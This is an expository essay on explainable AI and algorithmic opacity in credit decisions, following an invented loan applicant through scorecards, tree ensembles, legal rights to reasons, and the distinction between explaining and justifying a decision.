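# Explainability and Algorithmic Opacity in Decisions About People

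## How models decide about people, and why explanations came to be demanded

Banks, hospitals, universities and insurers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a course of treatment, a university place or an insurance policy. Such a model takes information about a person and produces a number or a verdict. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the workings. A system is opaque to a person who does not know, or cannot find out, how it reaches its outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on making those outputs understandable to people.

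The decision-subject is the person a decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model to make or support the decision, and it may have bought the model from a separate developer. How models are used to decide about people is easiest to see in consumer lending, where US firms have scored applicants by formula since the late 1950s.

### From a credit file to a decision

Before credit scoring, a loan officer read each application and judged it. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), officers often applied a series of tests, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject an application that failed one test without considering the others. A scoring system weighs all its factors together, so a strong record in one area can make up for a weak one in another, and identical files get identical scores. Scoring a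 few million applications also costs little more than scoring a few hundred. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers had a scoring system.

To build a scoring model, a developer starts with the records of past borrowers whose outcomes are known. The sample needs many borrowers who defaulted as well as many who repaid, and the traditional rule of thumb is at least 1,500 defaults. The developer computes features from each record as it stood before the outcome was known. A feature is one item of information about the person, such as the number of late payments or credit utilisation (the outstanding balance divided by the credit limit). Credit records can yield hundreds of features, but a typical scoring model uses eight to fifteen. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best separate the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid,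 and the developer checks the result on records not used in the fitting.

The fitted model converts a new applicant's features into a score, such as a predicted chance of repayment. To turn the score into a yes or a no, the deployer needs a threshold above which the answer is yes. The prediction alone does not determine that threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a default costs it *l*. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected profit is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). A lender that loses about 2.85 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan therefore breaks even at *p* = 0.74. Another lender with the same model and higher profit margins could set a lower threshold and approve people whom the first one rejects. The Federal Reserve Board notes that no universal threshold exists and that each lender chooses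 its own to suit its business strategy.

### Scorecards, ensembles of trees and language models

The traditional credit model is a points-based scorecard. Developers usually fit it by logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds of default. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two complete scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. These are some of the points from the one they designed by hand:

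| Feature | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | up to 10% | 26 |
| | 10–30% | 16 |
| | 30–60% | 0 |
| | 60–90% | −15 |
| | 90% or more | −27 |
| Payments 30–59 days late, last two years | none | 8 |
| | one | −14 |
| | two or more | −29 |

Every additional 20 points doubles the odds that the borrower will not default. An applicant who uses 85% of the available credit gets 41 points fewer than one who uses 8%, which divides those odds by about four. One late payment removes another 22 points and roughly halves the odds. Anyone with the full table can redo the sum by hand. An algorithm chose the bands and features for the second scorecard, which did almost exactly as well on new cases, scoring 0.8517 against 0.8502 on a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking of good and bad borrowers.

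The 41 points are the same in every file, which is convenient but also a limitation. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that the conventional method gives 85% utilisation the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. A human analyst might well read those two files differently.

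A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit utilisation is above 80% and, if so, whether the person missed a payment in the last year. Each path through the questions ends in a prediction, so the same utilisation can count heavily on one path and hardly at all on another. An ensemble combines many trees. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of the outputs of all the trees, often hundreds. A patient person can read any one tree, but it is much harder to work out from hundreds of them how high utilisation affected one applicant's score.

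Lenders accept this because ensembles predict better. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports that three kinds of ensemble consistently beat logistic regression and single decision trees. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), ensembles' lead over simpler models on credit benchmarks is large enough that institutions are unwilling to give it up.

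A language model can read the application file as text, so nobody has to give it a list of features. Poretschkin and Naeven grade models by how much of the rule comes from the data. In plain logistic regression, the developer chooses the form of the rule and the data only set the numbers in it. With trees, the data also determine the rule's form. With large language models, the data shape even the features, which the model learns during training.

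In two recent bank projects, language models and agents do supporting work on loan applications. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) reports on a language model that checked corporate loan files at Erste Bank in Austria against 36 rules from the bank's lending policy. Across 11 files, the model flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions that staff already knew about and some that they had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. It missed one of the other two exceptions because the file listed conditions from a previous loan and the model could not tell which loan they applied to.

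That prototype attaches a written justification to every verdict. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, warn that such text may not reflect the actual basis for the output, yet can look authoritative because it is fluent.

### Ana's application

Ana, an invented applicant, applies for a loan. The lender uses an ensemble of decision trees to predict each applicant's chance of repayment and approves those above 0.74. Ana has high credit utilisation (U), a short credit history (H) and a recent missed payment (M). A reference applicant with low utilisation, a long history and no missed payment scores 0.85 and gets the loan. Ana scores 0.62, so the lender refuses her.

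The three features are realistic. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, weights payment history at 35%, amounts owed at 30% and length of credit history at 15%. Those weights describe borrowers in general, so Ana cannot learn from them how much each item counted against her.

Ana's score is 0.23 below the reference applicant's and 0.12 below the threshold. If the model's predictions are accurate on average, about 62 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay. The lender has therefore found that lending to people with records like hers is riskier than it wants, not that Ana herself would default. Because trees let features interact, there is no obvious way to divide the 0.23 among the three features. For example, a missed payment may lower the score more in a short history than in a long one.

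### Where the demand for explanations came from

If Ana lives in the United States, her right to ask why is older than most of the technology. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 in response to widespread discrimination in lending, as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) recounts. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* then gave refused applicants the right to a statement of the "specific reasons". The same law already addressed scoring, in a clause on any "empirically derived credit system" that considers age.

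Legislators hoped that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, a theory that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces in the legislative record. They also hoped that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", a phrase that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) quote from the same record in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

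Computer scientists already wanted explanations from their programs in the 1970s. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A model that learns from data may have no comparable list of rules, and concern grew as such models spread. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale argued that firms in search, finance and reputation scoring track people closely while secrecy and complexity hide the firms' own methods. Reviewers mostly praised the book. One of them, Alan Rubel, also asked whether the black boxes in those three sectors share anything besides obscurity, and whether transparency matters equally in all of them.

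When DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced its XAI programme in 2016, it wanted explanations for a different audience, the people who use the system. Its aim was models that a human operator could understand, and could decide whether to trust, without losing much performance. In Ana's case, the operator would be the loan officer.

European debate returned to the people whom decisions are about. After the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, also in 2016, lawyers argued over whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Barocas and colleagues report that they also argued over whether any such right concerns the specific decision or the model behind it.

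### The argument from opacity to explainable AI

These strands have different histories, but they combine into one argument for XAI:

1. Decisions that deployers make with these models are opaque to the people they affect.
2. What those people lack is an account of the decision's basis.
3. XAI can supply that account.
4. Deployers owe it to them.
5. With it, people can challenge decisions and can trust with good reason.

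If all five premises hold, deployers of opaque models should use XAI to explain their decisions to the people concerned.

The first premise looks the safest, and Rystrøm and colleagues give it some support from public administration. They argue that when even experts cannot inspect a model's logic, officials struggle to show that a decision met the legal requirements and citizens struggle to contest it. They add that the available explanations are approximations, which is already a difficulty for the third premise. A model can also be opaque to some people and not to others. If a lender keeps its scorecard secret, the scorecard is opaque to Ana even if its developer can recite it from memory, and XAI is poorly suited to fixing that kind of opacity.

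In the second premise, the "basis" of a decision means the data, the rule, the evidence for the rule and the standards applied. For Ana, that includes her credit file, the ensemble of trees, the past borrowers whose records shaped it, and the lender's chosen cutoff of 0.74. She can learn something about how the rule treated her file from a letter that cites high utilisation, but not whether the file is correct, how well utilisation predicts default among people with short histories, or why the cutoff is 0.74 rather than 0.60. If the third premise is true only of the kind of information in the letter, while the second and fifth require the rest of the basis, the argument fails even though each premise sounds right on its own.

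The third premise also requires the explanation to match what the model did. The anti-discrimination purpose of 1976 depends on this match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that a lender could otherwise cite an innocuous reason when the real reason was a protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

The fourth premise is a moral claim, and neither a statute nor an experiment can establish it alone. If deployers do owe people an account of the basis for a decision, and XAI does not provide one, then they should use models that people can follow or find some other way to decide, rather than add explanations to their black boxes.

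The fifth premise is a prediction about what people will do with an explanation. Its advocates, as Barocas and colleagues describe them, expect explanations to help people navigate the rules that govern their lives and recognise when they should contest a decision. Decades of credit notices give some reason to doubt this. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites analysts who find the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. What Ana needs from an explanation also depends on her goal. To get the refusal overturned, she needs to know whether the lender made a mistake, such as recording a missed payment that was not hers. To get a loan next year, she needs to know which changes would lift her above 0.74, even if the refusal was correct. An explanation could also make her more confident in the lender whether or not its model is any good, but the premise requires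 explanations that raise her trust in a sound model and lower it in a bad one.

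## What makes a decision system opaque, and to whom

The argument for XAI assumes that deployers' decisions are opaque to the people they affect. This is true for Ana, who does not know how the lender arrived at 0.62. The loan officer may know a little more than she does and the developer much more, and Ana could know more tomorrow if the lender sent her a copy of the model. Opacity is therefore a relation between a system, a person and a time.

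### What an opaque process keeps from a person

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand so many fast and complex computations.

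He did not specify which elements are relevant, except to say that it depends on the kind of process. It can also depend on the person, since one mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, is more specific. An element is, for example, a step in turning inputs into outputs, and it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the result. By that test, a developer who can look up every number inside a model may still know little, because they may not know what any one number contributes.

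*Grounds for trust* (2019) treats the relevant elements as the steps of a justification and distinguishes two reasons a person may not know them. The person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them all. Ana has no access to the lender's trees, while the developer can inspect every tree but cannot take in hundreds of them together.

The word "all" makes the definition very strict. Under it, a scorecard process is opaque both to a loan officer who knows everything about the scorecard except the reason for one of its bands and to Ana, who has never seen it. Humphreys notes that readers can construct a partial version of the definition for themselves. The partial version is more useful for decisions about people because it matters a great deal which elements someone is missing.

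"Impossible" here means impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Zednik therefore expects better analytic tools to make possible some of what is now impossible. Humphreys accepts that opacity would also disappear if someone found an exact formula for a problem that now needs a long simulation.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, divide opacity differently. They call a system opaque in practice if people could understand it but it has too many connections to check, or if its makers retrain it before anyone can finish a review. They call it opaque in principle if no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, partly because such systems set some of their own program from the data. But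 data also set the points in Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard, which anyone can read, so being set from data is not enough to make a system opaque. Wood and Rebera allow that small models may be transparent, which suggests that the size and form of the learned rule matter more than the fact that a machine learned it.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Jenna Burrell's influential paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company or state agency may keep its system secret to protect a competitive advantage or to stop people from gaming it. People may lack the specialist skill of reading code. And machine learning handles so many features at once, in such an unfamiliar way, that its workings do not fit human reasoning even when an expert examines them. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity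 itself, but identifies the third kind, the opacity of scale, as a variant of Humphreys's notion. It also concludes that the remedy should depend on the source.

Publishing the code removes only the secrecy. If Ana does not program, she cannot make sense of the file, and an expert who reads it for her must still deal with the system's scale. With a learned model, the code may even be the least informative part, because a short program can run a model whose rule lies in thousands of numbers learned from data. *Seeing without knowing* makes the same point about transparency in general, arguing against the assumption, which people often make, that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

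A decision system can be opaque because its rule is secret or because its model is too complex to understand. Suppose one lender refuses everyone whose credit utilisation is above 80% and tells nobody. The rule fits in a single line of code, and the lender could end the opacity by explaining it to applicants in one sentence. Suppose a second lender posts its whole ensemble of trees online. An applicant and any statistician she hires can download it, but neither can say in general how utilisation affects the score, so the system remains opaque even though the lender has disclosed everything.

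Rystrøm and colleagues point out that government benefit systems can be too large for a person to follow even without machine learning, because they can contain thousands of intersecting hand-written rules. They add that people can read a rule and still miss its effects. A rule that denies a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months looks neutral, but it may turn away women who were on maternity leave.

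### The algorithm, the code and the run

Experts with full access to a system can still lack three kinds of knowledge about it. Creel (2020) focuses on these in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, setting aside secrecy and illiteracy. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

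Her examples come mostly from science. Climate modellers add local patches to make their programs work, and after enough patches the program may no longer follow the algorithm they would describe, which reduces functional transparency. Structural opacity hid coding errors in two standard cosmology packages until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in both and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and nobody could discover that corruption by studying the algorithm or the code.

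Run transparency matters most to someone like Ana who suspects a mistake. If the missed payment in her file belongs to another person, the lender's trees may be working as intended, and understanding them completely would not reveal the error. Creel gives a related example from criminal justice, where software predicts reoffending partly from prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the bias is in the data, and a defendant could not find it by reading the code.

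Creel also objects to the idea that a process becomes transparent once a person can examine each step slowly enough. Speed is a minor obstacle, since programmers can inspect the logs afterwards. The larger obstacles are the number of steps and how they interact. Following one calculation from start to finish doesn't make the whole model transparent either, because a model too complicated to understand may still have a few simple paths.

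A person can check a single decision made by a lender's tree ensemble even when nobody has an overview of the rule. Suppose the ensemble has 300 trees, and a clerk must answer three yes-or-no questions in a row to get a number from each. To reproduce one applicant's score, the clerk answers 900 questions and adds up 300 numbers. At ten seconds a question, the questions alone take two and a half hours, which is tedious but possible. However, each tree has eight possible endings, so the clerk has seen only 300 of the model's 2,400 numbers. The clerk can confirm that the lender calculated the score correctly but cannot say how a longer credit history would have changed it without going through the trees again.

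Machine learning adds a further complication because it involves at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that is learned. A developer can know the learning algorithm in every detail and still not understand the rule it produced. With neural networks, the layered models on which language models are built, even the learning is hard to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and notes that it affects designers who have full access to the training process. Learning opacity is distinct from the opacity of the resulting predictions, although progress on it would probably help make those predictions easier to understand.

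A neural network also builds its own features, which may not match anything people have a word for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later name for this, "representational opacity". A tree ensemble largely avoids the problem because each question in its trees, however complex the trees are, is about something familiar, such as utilisation or a missed payment.

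### When no one holds all the evidence

In a long supply chain, the knowledge needed to explain a decision may be scattered or lost. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe decisions that emerge from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, with different organisations controlling different links. They argue that EU law is getting better at determining which organisation has the legal duty to explain, but that this organisation often does not hold the evidence it needs.

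Some opacity comes from incomplete records. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt (the instructions sent with each request), the documents the system looked up, the thresholds or any later processing. Providers also update or replace the models they host. If a hosted language model had scored Ana in the spring and she complained in the autumn, the lender might still have her application and the answer but be unable to tell which configuration produced her score of 0.62. Resubmitting the application wouldn't settle this, because it would test the system as it was in the autumn.

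This is why the time in Humphreys's definition matters. In the spring, the provider and the lender could have saved everything Ana needs. By autumn nobody can recover it, although none of it was ever too complex to understand. His "essential" opacity does not cover this case, because the obstacle is a missing record, not the nature of the person asking.

### Why an organisation may prefer to stay opaque

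Companies decide what to log and what to publish, and they may have reasons to keep both to a minimum. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) analyse these reasons with a standard idea from economics, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and knows more about its own conduct than the principal can check. They treat the public as the principal and the developers and deployers of decision systems, in both private firms and government agencies, as the agents.

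Cofone and Strandburg argue that although private lenders work for their owners, anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws also give them duties to the public. How far those duties extend is disputed, but much of the analysis relies only on the fact that disclosure exposes the lender to liability, embarrassment and competition, while applicants and the public get most of the benefit.

The same mismatch affects the design of the model. A lender that is very anxious to avoid defaults may refuse many people who would have repaid. These mistakes seriously harm the applicants and are almost invisible, because someone who never gets the loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. Opacity protects the lender from questions about whether it could have done better at a reasonable cost. People can still act in their own interest when decisions are automated, but they do so earlier, when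 they select the data, the objective and the vendor.

Organisations usually defend secrecy by appealing to trade secrets or to the danger of gaming. New York City school officials, for example, have used both to justify keeping parents in the dark about the workings of the admissions lottery. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

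- The model relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
- The change improves the result without improving the person's true eligibility.

Ana cannot lengthen her credit history at will or undo a missed payment. She could lower her utilisation by paying off debt, but that would probably make her a better risk, so it would not be gaming, unlike moving a balance out of sight for the month of the application.

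A third defence is that nobody can understand the model anyway. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the organisation chose the model, and that a more understandable one often performs nearly as well. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, however, found a substantial performance gap in lending. Their stronger reply is that a lender with an inscrutable model can still disclose what it trained the model to predict, which data it used and how often the model is wrong.

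They propose publishing error rates first, broken down by type of error and by group. An overall error rate of 10% can conceal a rate of 3% in one group and 35% in another, if the second group makes up about 22% of applicants. Applicants could not use such figures to game the system, and competitors would learn little from them that they could copy. An organisation with a large disparity would have to justify it or disclose more. Lenders would have to estimate their rates of wrongful refusal, perhaps by reviewing a sample of refused files more closely. The whole analysis is based on incentives, so it gives regulators a reason to doubt a lender's excuses but does not measure how many lenders are hiding something.

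### Four people and three models

The combined effect is clearest when the same four people face different models. The table assumes that the lender discloses only the reasons it must give refused applicants, and that the regulator can demand documents.

| | Ana | Loan officer | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Her file, the result and the stated reasons | The points for every item, if the lender shares them | The whole rule and the data behind it | The whole rule |
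| Tree ensemble | The same | The score and the threshold | Every tree and the score of any test case, without an overview of the rule | What the developer knows, given enough skilled staff |
| Hosted language model | The same, perhaps with a fluent justification | The text that went in and the answer that came out | The lender's contractor knows the prompt; the provider has the model's internal numbers | Whatever the firms kept |

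Ana's column hardly changes from row to row, so the premise that such decisions are opaque to the people they affect holds for her in all three cases, but for different reasons. The scorecard is opaque to her only because the lender hasn't disclosed the rule. The ensemble would be too large for her to follow even if the lender disclosed it. With the language model, she also faces unfamiliar features and missing records.

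The loan officer can do the job with nearly as little understanding of the system as Ana has. In Zednik's example of a loan-risk system, a bank teller needs to know what type of information to enter and which output to pass on to the colleague who decides. Knowing this doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. A regulator checking for discrimination can compare results across thousands of applicants without an overview of the trees, so the ensemble may be transparent enough for the regulator even though it is much too opaque for Ana.

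### Which remedy fits which kind of opacity

Almost all of a scorecard's opacity comes from secrecy, which disclosure removes. The disclosure need not be public, because a lender worried about gaming or competitors can show the sensitive parts to an auditor.

Education removes illiteracy, and people need much less education than the word "illiteracy" suggests. Ana could learn in minutes to add up a scorecard, and for anything harder she could rely on a consumer organisation that employs someone who reads code. But no course would teach her or that expert to hold 2,400 interacting numbers in mind.

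Using a simpler model removes the opacity caused by scale, though it may reduce accuracy. It does not address secrecy, because a lender can keep even a one-line rule secret.

Researchers, including those working on XAI, are trying to reduce the opacity of scale while keeping the complex model. They might also find meanings for some of the features that neural networks construct, though *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* quotes a 2017 paper by Humphreys and a co-author that raised the possibility that some are "permanently unknowable". XAI is therefore a remedy for people who have the model but cannot follow it.

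None of these remedies can restore a record that nobody kept. To prevent that kind of opacity, the deployer has to save the model version, prompt, inputs and threshold when it makes the decision, and its contracts with suppliers have to give it access to whatever they hold.

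## Explaining a decision and explaining its basis

When Ana asks the lender why it refused her, she may want to know which items in her file counted against her, or what entitles the lender to count those items against anyone. Under the argument for XAI, she needs to know the basis of the decision, which includes both.

### What Ana might mean by "why?"

The table separates six things she could be asking and gives the one-sentence reply that a candid lender might send to each.

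| What Ana wants to know | The lender's reply |
|---|---|
| What did you decide? | We have refused your application for a loan. |
| Which of my data moved the result? | Your high credit utilisation, short credit history and recent missed payment lowered your score. |
| By what rule? | Our ensemble of decision trees put your chance of repayment at 0.62, and we approve applicants above 0.74. |
| What evidence supports the rule? | When we tested the model on past borrowers whose records we had kept out of the fitting, about 62 of every 100 with scores like yours repaid. |
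| Why are this target and threshold acceptable? | We predict repayment because we make only loans that we expect to be profitable, and below 0.74 we would expect to lose money. |
| Who answers for it? | Our head of credit risk approved the model and the threshold, and our review team can have a person look at your case. |

The lender can answer the questions about Ana's data and the rule from her file, the model and the threshold. To answer the others, it needs test results, its lending policy and a record of who approved what. Its reply about the rule identifies the rule without stating it, because the model's hundreds of decision trees are too long to write out in a sentence. Its reply about the threshold gives the lender's motive, which Ana may not accept as a justification.

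A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing four kinds of explanation: factual (what influenced the result), normative (why the standards are just), actionable (how to correct the result or have it reviewed) and institutional (who approved it and who supervises them). *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also separates the evidence for a rule, which it calls epistemic justification, from the acceptability of using it, which it calls moral justification. The first concerns reliability, and the second concerns fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. An unreliable model will almost certainly be unfair, but reliability does not guarantee fairness. Reliability also depends on a model's whole track record, so an account of Ana's case alone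 could not establish it.

US credit notices usually name the data that counted against an applicant without explaining how it was used. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, quote official commentary under which a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They also describe a real scoring system from the early years of the notices that shows how much this can leave out. The system gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points for up to about three and a half years. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Suppose the lender refused someone after a year at the same address and truthfully cited "length of residence". The applicant would probably decide to stay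 put, and would have three points fewer a year later.

### General workings, specific decisions and the process behind them

A similar problem arose when lawyers debated what the GDPR entitles people to know. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explanations of *system functionality*, such as a system's general logic and purpose, from explanations of *specific decisions*, such as the weights and circumstances behind one person's result. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before Ana applies, the lender can tell her what types of data it considers and what it uses the score for. It can tell her that she scored 0.62 and how her own data contributed only after the decision.

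Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that the distinction does not hold. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, and the same trees decide every case, so a complete description of the model, together with Ana's data, already determines her score. This is right about complete descriptions, but Ana could do little with one that ran to hundreds of trees. The distinction still applies to descriptions short enough for people to use. Ana could not learn what happened in her case from a list of the features that matter most on average, and she would need more than an account of her own case to learn how the model treats anyone else.

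Both sides of this dispute focus mainly on describing the system. Someone who knew how the trees work in general and how they produced 0.62 could still ask why the lender relies on them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws a line that takes in more of the basis. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, written for organisations that use AI, separates *outcome-based* explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision, from *process-based* ones, which cover how the organisation designed and governs the system. It applies this division to six types of explanation:

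- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- Data: what information went into the decision and into training the model.
- Safety and performance: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- Responsibility: who runs the system and whom to ask for a human review.
- Impact: how the system may affect the person and society.

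Together these would answer most of Ana's questions. The data explanation would cover her own file and the past borrowers whose records shaped the model. The performance explanation would include error rates, although the ICO accepts that an organisation may not be able to guarantee accuracy for any one individual. No type specifically covers the threshold, so a lender would have to include it under fairness or impact. Organisations may also leave out types they judge unnecessary in the context, so an applicant could receive a thorough rationale with no performance figures.

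Process explanations come closer to the basis of a decision than outcome explanations do, but a careful process can still produce a bad basis. A lender might keep minutes of every meeting about its threshold and then choose one that nobody outside the firm would defend. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) recommends combining the two, so that each explanation of a result comes with the records of design and development and a statement of what the system optimises. Ana would then learn from her letter that the developer fitted the trees to predict repayment, and she could ask whether repayment was the right thing to predict.

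### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas identify two reasons people may fail to understand a model even when they have full access to it. A model is *inscrutable* if its scale prevents anyone from grasping its rules. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can run the model in their head and predict how a change in the inputs would change the output. This is easiest when there are few features and each one moves the score steadily in one direction, without sudden jumps. A model is *nonintuitive* if people can see the rule but cannot sensibly explain why it holds.

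A model can have either property without the other. Ana's lender uses an inscrutable model with familiar features. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who install a web browser that did not come with their computer stay longer in their jobs. If a lender found a similar link with repayment and refused everyone who used the default browser, it would have the opposite problem. It could explain its rule completely in one sentence, and applicants would understand it but still want to know what browsers have to do with debt. The residence points are a milder example, since anyone can read them but it is hard to see why a two-year stay should count for less than a two-month one.

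XAI methods reduce inscrutability, but people who use the explanations to judge a model still rely on intuition. Selbst and Barocas show this with an experiment in which researchers applied an explanation method to a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. The researchers found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. It is easy to see that this is a mistake and to guess that it arose because wolves tend to live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing if the huskies had been the ones in the snow.

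Intuition is good at catching obvious errors but helps much less with a rule that is merely strange, and much of machine learning's value comes from finding patterns that people would not have thought of. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not solve this, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. Some legal scholars would reject a strange rule by default if it disadvantages a protected group, while technical researchers tend to keep any rule that is not obviously flawed. Both policies provide a default for when intuition gives no answer, but neither tests whether the rule is sound.

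Selbst and Barocas would ask the model's developers, "Why are these the rules?" They want developers to document the lender's goals and constraints, the options it considered and rejected, and how its staff use the scores. The browser rule would still seem just as strange, but these records could show whether the lender had tested it on new applicants and checked whom it excluded. Both matter more to an applicant than whether the rule sounds plausible.

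### Causes and justifications

An explanation of a model's output identifies what in the input caused the result, while a justification gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, takes this distinction from earlier work on contesting algorithmic decisions and notes that a similar distinction exists in law between how a decision came about and why it should stand.

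The word "reason" covers both, which causes confusion. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that someone who gives a reason for a decision typically gives a rule broader than the decision. If the lender tells Ana that her missed payment counted against her, she will assume that missed payments count against everyone to much the same extent. But in an ensemble of trees, the effect of a missed payment depends on the rest of the file, so Ana would be mistaking a cause in her own case for a general principle.

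Some lawyers conclude that people need justifications more than they need technical explanations. Malgieri (2021) argued this from the GDPR in *"Just" Algorithms*. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies the argument to credit scoring, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). He argues that explainable AI describes discovery. The parties to a trial expect the judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not an account of the judge's brain activity or passing thoughts. A judge who consults an expert cannot simply report that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to do so either. He would give the refused borrower the facts of the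 case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions and a chain of reasoning, but would not require the bank to reveal the model's inner workings.

For Ana, the chain might begin with her file, which shows high utilisation, a short history and a recent missed payment. About 62 of every 100 borrowers with similar scores repay. If the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $285 on a default, 100 such loans would earn $6,200 and lose $10,830. The lender's policy is to refuse loans it expects to lose money on, and no law or contract obliges it to make them. Ana could challenge any of these statements, but a list of three features with weights would let her dispute only the facts about her file.

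Górski's evidence that technical explanations fail consumers is weaker than his argument for justifications. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of XAI methods, such as text with the most influential fragments highlighted. The problem may be the presentation, and a borrower might find "recent missed payment" easier to use than a lawyer finds a highlighted paragraph.

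The main risk is that a justification can be a rationalisation. A lender could refuse Ana because of where she lives and then justify the refusal by her utilisation. Every fact in that argument might be correct, yet none would have caused the refusal. Górski acknowledges that language models could write justifications that seem convincing, and that they sometimes present false information as fact. He proposes adding hand-written rules based on experts' knowledge of how the scoring system works. Such rules would help only as far as they match what the scoring system did, which is the causal information he wanted to keep in the background.

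To limit rationalisation, US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. Brandes recounts that the agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. A similar rule for lenders would require them to write down their reasons at the time, but those records could still be false. Brandes designed four automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record can pass all of them, because software can confirm that a record is complete and consistent but not that it is true. Brandes also looked at 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. The sample is small, but in 18 of the statements no free text explained why the item fell under the cited rule, and citing a rule does not justify a restriction without that explanation.

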